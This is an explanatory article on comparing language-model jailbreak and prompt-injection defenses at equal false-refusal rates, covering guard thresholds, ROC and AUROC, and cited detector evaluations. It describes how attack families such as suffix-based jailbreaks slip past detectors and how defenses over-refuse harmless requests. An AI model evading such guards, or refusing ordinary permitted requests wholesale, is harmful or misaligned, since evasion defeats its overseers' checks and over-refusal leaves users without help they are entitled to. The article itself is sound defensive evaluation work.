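# Comparing Language Model Jailbreak Defenses at Equal False-Refusal Rates

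## What is an operating point, and why should two defenses share one?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to decline requests for things like weapons instructions or malware, but users keep finding phrasings that the training does not cover. A jailbreak defense is anything the developer adds to the model or changes inside it to block those attempts.

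Defenses can also refuse harmless requests. A pharmacist who asks what dose of a drug is fatal can get the same refusal as a poisoner. A defense can almost always stop more attacks by refusing more harmless requests, and one that refuses everything stops every attack. In *SoK*, a survey with experiments, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen defenses on a version of XSTest with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts. Two of the defenses let no harmful request succeed on either of two models, but they also refused all 250 harmless prompts.

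A defense's operating point is the share of attacks it stops together with the share of harmless requests it refuses at the same setting. The first figure means little without the second. Most defenses have many possible operating points, one per setting. If two defenses are compared at different ones, their results can differ because one is better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, because one was set more strictly, or both. Comparing them at the same false-refusal rate removes the second reason.

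### The main kinds of defense

The most common defenses in such comparisons are guards, which are classifiers that read a request, a response or the model's internal activations and decide whether to block. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of guards, sorts them partly by when they act. An input guard is quick because it reads the request before the model does, but it has to classify the request without access to the reply. An output guard has to wait for the reply. Some guards read both together. The "exchange classifier" in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks the reply as the model produces it, always alongside the request.

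Other guards use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A simple classifier called a linear probe can take a weighted sum of these numbers and return a score for harmfulness. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. But it needs access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model don't have.

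Prompt-based defenses have no separate classifier. Self-Reminder, for example, adds text that reinforces the model's safety instructions. SmoothLLM, a related method, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and takes a vote over the model's replies. Some developers retrain the model itself. In a prompt-based defense or a retrained model, the refusal is usually just part of the text the model writes, with no number to adjust.

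### From a score to a refusal

A guard normally produces such a number. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, show how to get one from a guard that is itself a language model. They ask the model for a verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe", and read the probability it gives to each word. The score is the probability of "Unsafe" after the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. A filter that looks for garbled text might use a different score, such as how improbable the wording is according to a language model.

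The threshold is the score above which the guard blocks a prompt. For scores between 0 and 1, the usual default is 0.5, but it can be changed. Raising the threshold makes the guard block fewer prompts, both harmless and harmful, and lowering it makes the guard block more of both.

Two guards can be compared fairly if their thresholds are set so that the same share of harmless prompts scores above each one. Using the same threshold for both doesn't ensure this, because their scales are not comparable. One guard may score most harmless prompts below 0.1 and another may score them around 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would be lenient for the first and strict for the second.

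### Four rates from one table of counts

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 benign prompts and 200 attacks to a model with an input guard. The tester tries each attack once, and each has a different harmful goal. The numbers below are invented. The second column of counts shows the results for the same guard and prompts after the tester raises the threshold.

| Invented example | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
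|---|---:|---:|
| **1,000 benign prompts** | | |
| Guard flags the prompt | 40 | 5 |
| Guard passes it, model refuses | 10 | 13 |
| Model answers | 950 | 982 |
| **200 attacks** | | |
| Guard flags the prompt | 180 | 110 |
| Guard passes it, model gives no harmful answer | 8 | 36 |
| Model gives a harmful answer | 12 | 54 |
| **Rates** | | |
| False positive rate | 4% | 0.5% |
| False refusal rate | 5% | 1.8% |
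| True positive rate | 90% | 55% |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 27% |

Two of the rates describe the guard alone. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags, which is at first 40 out of 1,000. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attack inputs that it flags, 180 out of 200.

The other two rates describe the whole system. The false refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the system declines, whether the guard or the model declines them. At the lower threshold, the guard declines 40 and the model declines another 10, for a rate of 5%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer from the defended system, here 12 out of 200.

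Raising the threshold lets through 35 benign prompts that the guard used to block. The model itself refuses three of these, so the false refusal rate falls by slightly less than the FPR. The higher threshold also lets through 70 more attacks, of which 42 succeed. The same guard has moved from one operating point, 90% detection at 4% FPR, to another, 55% detection at 0.5% FPR.

In real systems, a guard's rates can differ widely from those of the whole system. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a filter blocked none of 100 benign prompts, an FPR of zero, but the system still refused 8 of them because the model behind the filter did. Wang and colleagues put Llama Guard, an openly available guard model, in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as an input guard. It flagged roughly 30% of attack prompts on average over nine attack methods, but the average attack success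 rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%. Most of the attacks it flagged must have been ones that would have failed without it.

Attack success is also the harder rate to measure. It is easy to count how often a guard fired, but a judge, now usually another language model, has to decide whether an answer was harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same text to the same automated judge twice, the verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. This inconsistency alone may explain a difference of a point or two in attack success.

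Papers name these rates differently, and two papers that both report "FPR 2%" may have counted different things. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses "false positive rate" for refusals in the system's final output, which is the false refusal rate as defined here, while Wang and colleagues use the same term for benign queries that the guard flags or blocks. Mia and colleagues use "over-refusal rate" and count a partial refusal as a refusal, whereas *DoubtProbe* does not count a cautious answer as a refusal if it is still materially useful.

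### How two guards change places

Suppose the guard in the table, Guard A, has a rival, Guard B, and each is evaluated in its own report. Guard A catches 90% of attacks at its default threshold, and Guard B catches 70%. A reader who sees only those two numbers will choose Guard A.

But B's maker chose a threshold that flags only 0.5% of benign prompts, and A's 90% came at 4%. The obvious thing to do is to set both guards to each rate in turn (again with invented numbers):

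| Share of attacks caught | At 0.5% FPR | At 4% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guard A | 55% | 90% |
| Guard B | 70% | 80% |

Which guard is better depends on how many false refusals a buyer can accept. At a false-refusal rate of 0.5%, B is ahead by 15 points, and at 4%, A is ahead by 10. The original reports compared the top right cell with the bottom left one, which doesn't help a buyer choose because the two cells are at different false-refusal rates.

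Real detectors can also swap ranks when the threshold changes. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that read a model's internals, including a linear probe and MTK, which tracks how a prompt's position relative to known benign and malicious examples changes from layer to layer. On Llama-3, with thresholds set for 5% FPR, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average over twelve attack families, and the probe caught 68.3%. At 1% FPR, MTK caught 17.4% and the probe caught 41.6%. The two detectors had similar FPRs on separate benign prompts (3.2% and 3.0% at the 5% setting, 0.6% and 0.4% at the 1% setting), so unequal strictness does not explain the reversal.

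A guard's catch rate can fall further than Guard A's, which dropped from 90% to 55%. One of the guards that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. At its default threshold, it caught an average of 76.9% of unsafe texts across nine test sets, while flagging 15.3% of safe texts. When they tightened the threshold to allow false flags on only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones.

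### The matched comparison

A matched comparison compares defenses after each has been set to the same false-refusal budget on the same benign data. The budget is the highest false-refusal rate allowed. The procedure has five steps, and their order matters.

1. **Fix the budget.** Choose the number, say 1%, before looking at any attack results. A tester who picks it afterwards can pick the one at which a favorite wins.
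2. **Set each threshold on the same benign calibration data.** Run every guard on one collection of harmless prompts and sort each guard's scores. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, ten may be flagged, so the threshold goes at the eleventh-highest score and the guard blocks whatever scores above it. The thresholds will be different numbers for different guards, as they should be. No attack prompts enter into this step.
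3. **Freeze the thresholds.** From here on each defense is a finished object. If someone adjusts one of them later, its test starts again from step 2.
4. **Check the realized FPR on fresh benign data.** The realized FPR is the false positive rate measured on new benign prompts after the threshold has been fixed. It will seldom equal the budget exactly, and it belongs in the report next to the budget.
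5. **Run the attacks.** Measure TPR and attack success against the frozen defenses, preferably separately for each attack family, meaning each group of jailbreaks made by the same method.

Step 2 is called threshold calibration. It is mostly unrelated to probability calibration, which adjusts a guard's scores so that 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm. A guard can have a good threshold even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

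Step 2 requires the same benign data for both defenses because a false-refusal rate depends on the prompts as well as the defense. A 1% budget on one set of prompts is therefore not equivalent to a 1% budget on another. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two prompt-based defenses that refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the same two defenses raised the refusal rate by about 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model.

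Step 4 matters because a threshold set on one group of prompts can produce a different FPR on another. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% FPR on a curated set of instructions, the realized FPR on prompts from real users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Without the check, readers would have assumed it was still 5%.

The budget should cover all of the system's false refusals, including the model's own. In the invented example, both guards stand in front of the same model, so matching their FPRs comes close to matching the false-refusal rates users experience. If the guards stand in front of different models, matching FPRs may not do this, because one model may refuse far more often than the other on its own.

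Cunningham and colleagues followed roughly this procedure to compare their exchange classifier with the company's previous system, which used one classifier for requests and another for replies. They set both systems' thresholds to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had people attack each system. The attackers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query in the new system. The comparison was imperfect because the two systems protected different Claude models. The researchers argue that this matters little because earlier work had found that robustness came mainly from the classifiers. That is plausible, but using the same model for both systems would have been a cleaner test.

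### Where the idea comes from

Radar engineers faced the same problem in the Second World War. An operator who reported every flicker on the screen would miss no aircraft but would raise many false alarms over birds. The engineers drew this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) over all thresholds. Psychologists later used the curve to study perception. Statisticians had a matching principle in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which fixes the FPR and identifies the test with the highest TPR at that rate.

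Machine-learning security researchers adopted the practice of reporting detection at one low false positive rate largely from work on membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) complained that published attacks looked good because nobody had reported their false positives. Most records were never in the training data, so a high false positive rate makes such an attack useless.

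In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that attacks should be evaluated by their TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%. They noted that designing for low false positive rates was already typical in many areas of computer security. To show why accuracy is a poor measure, they compared two hypothetical attacks that are equally accurate. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, which is a serious breach of privacy. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, which makes it worthless. A real attack they tested was right 60% of the time on a balanced set but identified no one at an FPR of 0.1%. They also objected to AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, because it averages over false positive rates that no one would accept.

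*LeakBoost* (2026) describes the focus on low false-positive rates as the convention in recent membership-inference work, and Tehabsim and colleagues cite Carlini's group when they ask for the same reporting from jailbreak detectors. The reason for it differs somewhat between the two fields. In membership inference, the attacker runs the detector, so false positives make the attacker's own results less reliable. Defenders run jailbreak guards, whose false positives affect users who asked harmless questions.

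## How do results at a single threshold mislead?

A system can lower its attack success rate by refusing requests at random. A defense tested at one setting may do no better than random refusal, and readers can't tell from its attack success rate alone.

### The random-refusal line

Suppose that attacks on an undefended model succeed for a share A of harmful goals, and that the model answers every harmless request. A developer then adds a filter that refuses each request with probability r, whatever the request contains. An attack now succeeds only if the filter lets it through, which has probability 1 − r, and if it would have worked on the bare model, which has probability A. The filter ignores content, so the two events are independent and their probabilities multiply:

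- attack success = A(1 − r)
- false refusals = r

On a graph of attack success (vertical axis) against false refusals (horizontal axis), these points form a straight line from A, where the filter refuses nothing, down to zero, where it refuses everything. A defense on or above that line has shown no ability to tell attacks from benign requests. The two defenses that refused all 250 harmless prompts in the test by Mia and colleagues are at the end of the line where false refusals reach 100%.

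Suppose A, the attack success rate without a defense, is 40%, and a new defense lowers it to 30%. Random refusal gets the same result with r = 25%, because 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the defense refuses 25% of harmless requests, it does no better than random refusal. If it refuses only 2% of them, random refusal at that rate would leave attack success at 39.2%, so the defense improves on random refusal by 9.2 percentage points.

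If the bare model already refuses a share f₀ of harmless requests, the line starts at f₀ instead of zero. At a total false refusal rate of f, random refusal gives an attack success rate of A(1 − f)/(1 − f₀).

Rearranged, the formula gives the share of requests a random filter would have to refuse to match a defense, which is one minus the ratio of defended to undefended attack success. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests a rule-based defense on 33 models, and the share of responses to malicious prompts with harm scores of 8 to 10 out of 10 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. A random filter would have to refuse 46% of all requests to achieve the same reduction. The Llama Guard filter that Wang and colleagues tested cut attack success by only one percentage point from 23.7%, which a random filter could match by refusing about 4% of requests. If the Llama Guard filter flagged more than 4% of harmless requests, random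 refusal would have achieved the same reduction while refusing fewer harmless requests.

Some defenses make models more likely to refuse both harmful and benign queries. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) compares refusal probabilities for the two groups with and without various defenses. Safety reminders and retraining raised the probability for both groups without necessarily widening the gap between them, while defenses that rewrite the query did widen it. A general rise in refusals resembles lowering a guard's threshold more than refusing at random, because the queries that the model was already close to refusing are refused first. A table that lists only attack success would show an improvement for both kinds of defense.

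Random refusal also fails against an attacker who can retry. If the filter decides independently each time and r is 25%, it blocks three attempts in a row only 1.6% of the time. Assuming that an attack which works once on the bare model works every time, three attempts raise attack success in the example from 30% to 39.4%, and success after k attempts is A(1 − rᵏ). *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in web pages, counts an adaptive attack as successful if any attempt works, and reports first-attempt success separately. A tester who counts this way should compare a defense with A(1 − rᵏ) instead of the straight line. Most guards give the same prompt the same score every time, so retrying helps only if the attacker changes the prompt.

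### Defaults, accuracy and F1

At a threshold of 0.5, a guard blocks anything it scores as more likely harmful than not. That threshold would make sense if the scores were accurate probabilities for real traffic and if blocking a harmless user were exactly as bad as missing an attack. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the two errors are equally bad. Attacks are rare, so a deployed detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss an attack. It is also doubtful that the scores are accurate probabilities for real traffic. According to *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025), open training datasets usually hold about as many malicious prompts as benign ones, while in production benign prompts far outnumber malicious ones. Developers also train on different data, which is one reason guards' scales differ.

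Developers who use a threshold other than 0.5 don't agree on which value to use. Gakh and Bahsi tested products that detect prompt leaks, attacks that try to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Vigil, can run the same classifier. LLM Guard fixes its threshold at 0.92, while Vigil lets the user choose, with a recommended value of 0.98.

| Same classifier, different thresholds | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | F1 |
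|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard, 0.92 | 99.9% | 12.7% | 0.994 |
| Vigil, 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% | 0.991 |
| Vigil, 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% | 0.983 |

Most of the difference between the top two rows is probably due to the threshold. Someone choosing between the products at their usual settings could easily mistake it for a difference in detector quality.

F1, in the last column, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. It doesn't help here, because it ranks the three settings by how many benign prompts they flag, with the worst first. This happens because the test set has 11,000 attacks and only 1,000 benign prompts. Gakh and Bahsi point out that a detector that flagged every prompt would score an F1 of 95.6%. They chose their thresholds with a version of F1 that gives precision eleven times the weight of recall, and it ranks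 the 0.999 threshold first. But they took that weight from the ratio of attacks to benign prompts in their data, so a test set with a different ratio would need a different weight.

Accuracy depends on the mix as well. If π is the share of attacks in the test set, then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

For the invented Guard A, with its 90% detection at 4% FPR and 55% at 0.5%, the setting with the higher accuracy changes with the share of attacks:

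| Guard A's accuracy | At 4% FPR | At 0.5% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half of the prompts are attacks | 93% | 77% |
| 1% of the prompts are attacks | 95.9% | 99.1% |

When attacks are rare, a guard can miss many of them and still score high accuracy. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) lists Llama Guard 2 with an accuracy of 96.1% on unfamiliar datasets, although it caught only 49.7% of attacks and its precision was 45.3%. These figures imply that attacks made up about 3.5% of the prompts, so a guard that never flagged anything would have scored about 96.5%.

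F1 can also barely change while the rates of false flags and missed attacks shift. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector for multimodal models, reports an F1 of 0.920 at a threshold of 0.35 and 0.926 at 0.40, and concludes that the detector isn't overly sensitive to the choice. But by its reported precision and recall, raising the threshold increases the share of missed attacks from zero to 1.8% and cuts false flags from about 17 to 14 per 100 attacks, a reduction of a fifth that many deployers would care about.

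Detectors with similar F1 scores can differ much more in how many benign prompts they flag. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Three had F1 scores of 0.714, 0.701 and 0.692, and flagged 53%, 50% and 87% of the benign prompts, respectively. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.667. On a separate set of 50 prompts, the F1 score of the researchers' own detector rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when they raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. They warn that choosing a threshold on the test data, as they did there, makes results look too good. On the 200 prompts, the best threshold for the same detector was 0.80.

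### Guards that reason before they decide

Chegini and colleagues at Apple ran the clearest experiment on how a better average can hide a worse operating point. To test whether written reasoning improves a guard, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning, then ran it both with reasoning and with an immediate verdict. The nine test sets covered prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTest) and model responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the response half of WildGuardTest). These sets test for unsafe text in general, including but not limited to jailbreaks.

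| Fine-tuned guard, average over nine sets | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning on. At a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), the guard would then catch almost two thirds fewer unsafe texts. Recall at 1% FPR was lower with reasoning than without it on all nine datasets. On XSTest's responses, the guard with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe texts at its default threshold but none at 1% FPR. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at 1% FPR.

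This happens because reasoning makes the guard's scores more extreme. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each word or word fragment and measured the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, it rose from 0.09 to 0.99. The average over all false positives also rose steadily. Reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of texts the guard misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and those of misclassified texts were less extreme.

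A guard with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a harmless text whether it scores 0.6 or 0.99, but the difference matters a great deal when someone raises the threshold. Suppose a guard flags 150 of 1,000 safe texts and must get down to ten. If the 150 score between 0.5 and 0.8 while most attacks score above 0.9, the threshold can move to 0.8 and let few attacks through. If the 150 score 0.99, as the attacks do, a threshold high enough to let 140 of them through will also let most of the attacks through.

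The loss of recall was more consistent across models than the gain in accuracy. Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models without fine-tuning them for the safety task. Reasoning lowered average recall at 1% FPR for all eight, by between 2 and 24 percentage points, but raised accuracy for only six. In a second task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, whether reasoning helped depended on the allowed FPR. At 1% FPR, the fine-tuned model Lynx-8B caught 35.4% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 46.5% without it. At 15% FPR, it caught 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without it.

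The researchers' remedies helped in part. Telling the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised one reasoning model's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at 1% FPR, though immediate verdicts still did better overall. Averaging the scores from the reasoning and no-reasoning modes worked well for detecting unsupported answers, and on the safety sets it brought recall at 1% FPR to within about three points of the no-reasoning mode. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked less well than using the word probabilities, and on several sets it caught nothing at 1% FPR. The researchers suspect that models use too few distinct numbers to allow a precise threshold.

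### The re-test of PromptGuard

PromptGuard is a small detector that Meta released in 2024 for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an application passes to a model, such as an email it has to summarize. Unlike a jailbreak, it is meant to take over the application's task and need not ask for anything harmful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models released alongside PromptGuard, says the detector "generalizes well to new distributions". PromptGuard's developers reported a true-positive rate of 71% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

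Jacob and colleagues re-tested it on about 24,000 prompts, including ordinary chatbot conversations as well as requests from applications:

| PromptGuard's threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

The threshold column shows that scores from PromptGuard, which does no reasoning, cluster near the top of the scale. More than half of the benign prompts it flagged at a threshold of 0.5 had scores above 0.999. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would still have left an FPR of at least 1.8%.

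The re-test used different data, so it doesn't prove that the developers' figure was wrong. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta report, gives the 71% figure for injections hidden in third-party text, with similar texts minus the injection as the benign examples. Jacob and colleagues used other attacks and a wider range of benign prompts. They also had to use PromptGuard's "jailbreak" label as a stand-in for injection, after its developers told them it was the closer match. Although both results are at 1% FPR, the fall from 71% to 12.8% therefore reflects changes in both the attacks and the benign data. Meta also later reported low recall for the original PromptGuard, though. Its model card for the next version, which hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reproduces, gives the original a recall of 21.2% at 1% FPR on a private jailbreak benchmark.

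Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detector, which they also called PromptShield. At 0.1% FPR, it caught 65.3% of injections and PromptGuard caught 9.4%. Size explains part of that gap, since PromptShield has 8 billion parameters and PromptGuard has 279 million. A PromptShield version with 184 million parameters caught 31.5%. PromptShield may also have benefited from training on other parts of the same benchmark, although the researchers used separate datasets for training and testing. They set every detector's threshold on the test data and write that they should have used separate validation data.

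### When one operating point is enough

The best argument for reporting results at a single threshold is that most users will use that threshold. According to its documentation, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, the successor to PromptGuard, labels text "benign" or "malicious" and makes a numerical score available through a helper function. Some products expose no usable score. The version of LLM Guard that Gakh and Bahsi tested returned only 0 or 1, so outsiders could measure only the shipped setting. Choosing a sensible threshold is also part of a developer's job, and testing at the default setting gives developers credit for doing it well.

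This argument holds for a buyer who will install one product unchanged and wants to know what to expect, provided that the report gives both error rates and the benign data resembles the buyer's traffic. It doesn't extend to ranking products. Mozilla.ai's documentation reports results for guards at their native settings. Its page *Prompt Guard* lists an FPR of 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts, and its page *Llama Guard* lists 12.6% for Llama Guard on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are meant to look harmful. Because the prompt sets differ, either guard might be the stricter one on a common set.

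The argument is weaker still when a product exposes its scores. Changing one number in Vigil cut its false positives from 5.0% to 1.4% and lowered its recall by 1.8 points. A deployer can make that change in a minute, and a tester who has saved the scores can report both settings without running the guard again.

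## What do ROC curves, AUROC and Pareto frontiers show, and what do they hide?

A tester who has saved a guard's scores can plot its results at every threshold as a ROC curve. Readers can then look up the true positive rate (TPR) at whatever false-refusal rate they can accept. Many papers instead report only the area under the curve (AUROC) or plot a defense as a single point, which can leave out the result a deployer needs.

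### From saved scores to a curve

To draw the ROC curve, the tester ranks the benign prompts and attacks together by score, from highest to lowest, and moves the threshold down the list. The curve goes up one step for each attack the threshold passes and right one step for each benign prompt. Suppose a guard scores five attacks at 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.41. Of ten benign prompts, three score 0.91, 0.62 and 0.55, and the rest score below 0.4.

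| Threshold (invented example) | FPR | TPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.93 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 30% | 100% |

A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Probability calibration usually preserves that order, so it leaves the curve unchanged. The number of benign prompts limits the curve's resolution. The false positive rate (FPR) moves in steps of 10 percentage points with ten benign prompts and 0.2 points with 500. Even with 500, the result at 1% FPR depends on how five prompts happen to score.

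A guard that returns only a label gives a single point on the ROC plot. Some software joins that point to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and reports the area underneath, but this area is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR and contains no information about other thresholds.

On a plot 10 centimeters wide with a linear axis, false positive rates below 1% share the leftmost millimeter. The 0.1% budget that Cunningham and colleagues used would be a tenth of a millimeter from the edge. A logarithmic axis gives equal widths to the ranges from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 100%, so a reader can see which guard has the higher true positive rate at the false positive rates a deployed system could tolerate. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the curve has to start at the smallest rate that can be measured from the data.

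### What AUROC averages

AUROC is the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, with each rate counted equally. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, counting ties as half. In the example above, the attack scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, so AUROC is 0.90.

The range below 1% FPR makes up one hundredth of that average, so a guard's results there contribute at most 0.01 to its AUROC. Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading AUROC can be. The "late" detector catches no attacks until its FPR reaches 5%, then catches all of them. The "early" detector catches 60% of attacks without any false positives and guesses at random about the rest.

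| | AUROC | Partial AUROC, FPR up to 10% | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Late detector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Early detector | 0.80 | 0.62 | 60.4% |

Partial AUROC is the average TPR up to a chosen limit on the FPR, here 10%. It leaves out rates that nobody would accept, but the score depends on the limit. The late detector still gets 0.50 because half of the range up to 10% lies above 5%. With a limit of 5%, it would get zero. Some software also rescales the partial area so that random guessing scores 0.5, so readers can't compare figures from two papers without knowing which version each one used.

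TPR at a fixed FPR is the height of the ROC curve at that FPR. It is the right metric for a deployer who has already set a maximum false-refusal rate, though it is noisier than AUROC because it depends on a few high-scoring benign prompts. AUROC is still useful early in development, when nobody has set that maximum and the goal is to learn whether a signal separates attacks from benign prompts at all.

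### High AUROC with low detection

Real detectors can closely resemble the late one. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internals on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). Besides MTK and the linear probe, they tested HiddenDetect, which detects signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. Gradients are the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model's weights. For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, which uses only the text and flags improbable wording.

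The attacks came from twelve published families of 19 to 500 prompts each, and none was adapted to the detectors. For the results below, the researchers set thresholds on prompts from real users and measured the actual FPR on 500 others. They counted flagged attack prompts rather than harmful answers prevented, because the automated judges of harm were unreliable. Of the 40 answers they checked that one judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

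| Llama-2, average over twelve families | AUROC | TPR, 5% setting | TPR, 1% setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Windowed perplexity has an AUROC barely above chance, but at the 1% FPR setting it caught 17.1% of attacks, more than MTK, with a lower realized FPR (0.6% against 1.4%). It caught every prompt in one family, whose attacks contain odd-looking strings, and that family accounts for about half of the 17.1%. Attacks in fluent language often scored below ordinary prompts, which lowered its AUROC.

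At the 1% setting, the linear probe caught an average of 41.6% of jailbreaks on Llama-3, and none of the four internal detectors did better on any model. MTK caught less than half that share on Llama-3, although its average AUROC of 0.962 was the highest in the study, compared with 0.938 for the probe.

The averages include some much more lopsided cases. SAA attacks add odd strings to the end of a request. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC against SAA was 0.942, yet at the 5% setting, where the realized FPR was 5.4%, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts. At a realized FPR of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Nearly all the SAA prompts must have scored in a narrow band just under the threshold for the 5% setting.

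If the scores of attacks and benign prompts formed two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 would catch about 73% of attacks at 5.4% FPR. The measured rate can be quite different. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and concluded that the gap depends both on how well the detector ranks an attack family's scores and on how those scores bunch around the threshold.

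The published SAA prompts all make the same underlying request, so the researchers also built a set with 850 different requests. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts, but 93.5% of the same requests without the SAA suffix.

### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

A detector can miss an attack family for two reasons. In a ranking failure, the attacks don't score higher than benign prompts, so no threshold would help. HiddenDetect's AUROC against SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, which means benign prompts outscored the attacks about nine times out of ten. In an operating-point failure, the attacks outscore most benign prompts but not the top few percent, so they fall below the threshold needed to stay within the false-refusal budget. MTK's AUROC against SAA on Llama-3 was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% setting.

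Users get no protection in either case, but a developer would respond differently to each failure. After an operating-point failure, the developer can check whether a slightly larger budget would catch the family, as it did on Llama-2. Fixing a ranking failure requires another detector or other training data. AUROC can reveal a ranking failure if a paper reports it for each family, but it can't reveal an operating-point failure.

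High AUROC with low detection was common in this study. Of the 16 detector-model combinations, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20% at the 5% setting. Nine combinations still did when SAA was excluded.

An average AUROC can also stay nearly constant while detection of one attack family varies widely. MTK's bank of known examples holds 1,600 prompts. Redrawing the bank at random, with nothing else changed, made MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral range from 0% to 100%. Replacing 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling SAA raised SAA detection on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered both, with SAA detection falling from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

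The researchers tried about 50 random seeds on each model, and the seeds in MTK's public release ranked first or second among them by average AUROC. The researchers don't speculate about why, but a paper that reports one run can easily report one that scored well by chance.

### When no threshold is good enough

A full threshold sweep can show whether a guard's false positives come from a poorly chosen threshold. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran such a sweep on detectors of prompt injections, which differ from jailbreaks but raise the same measurement problem. They tested four existing detectors and trained three more, including two based on the small language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT. On ordinary test prompts, both of these had an AUROC above 0.997. At 1% FPR, DeBERTa caught 98.4% of injections and DistilBERT caught 96.3%.

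DeBERTa had a slightly higher full AUROC than DistilBERT, but when Shire and Kim computed partial AUROC below 10% FPR, DistilBERT scored higher, with 0.937 to DeBERTa's 0.850. Based on the recall figures, I would have expected DeBERTa to score higher there too, and the two sets of figures are inconsistent.

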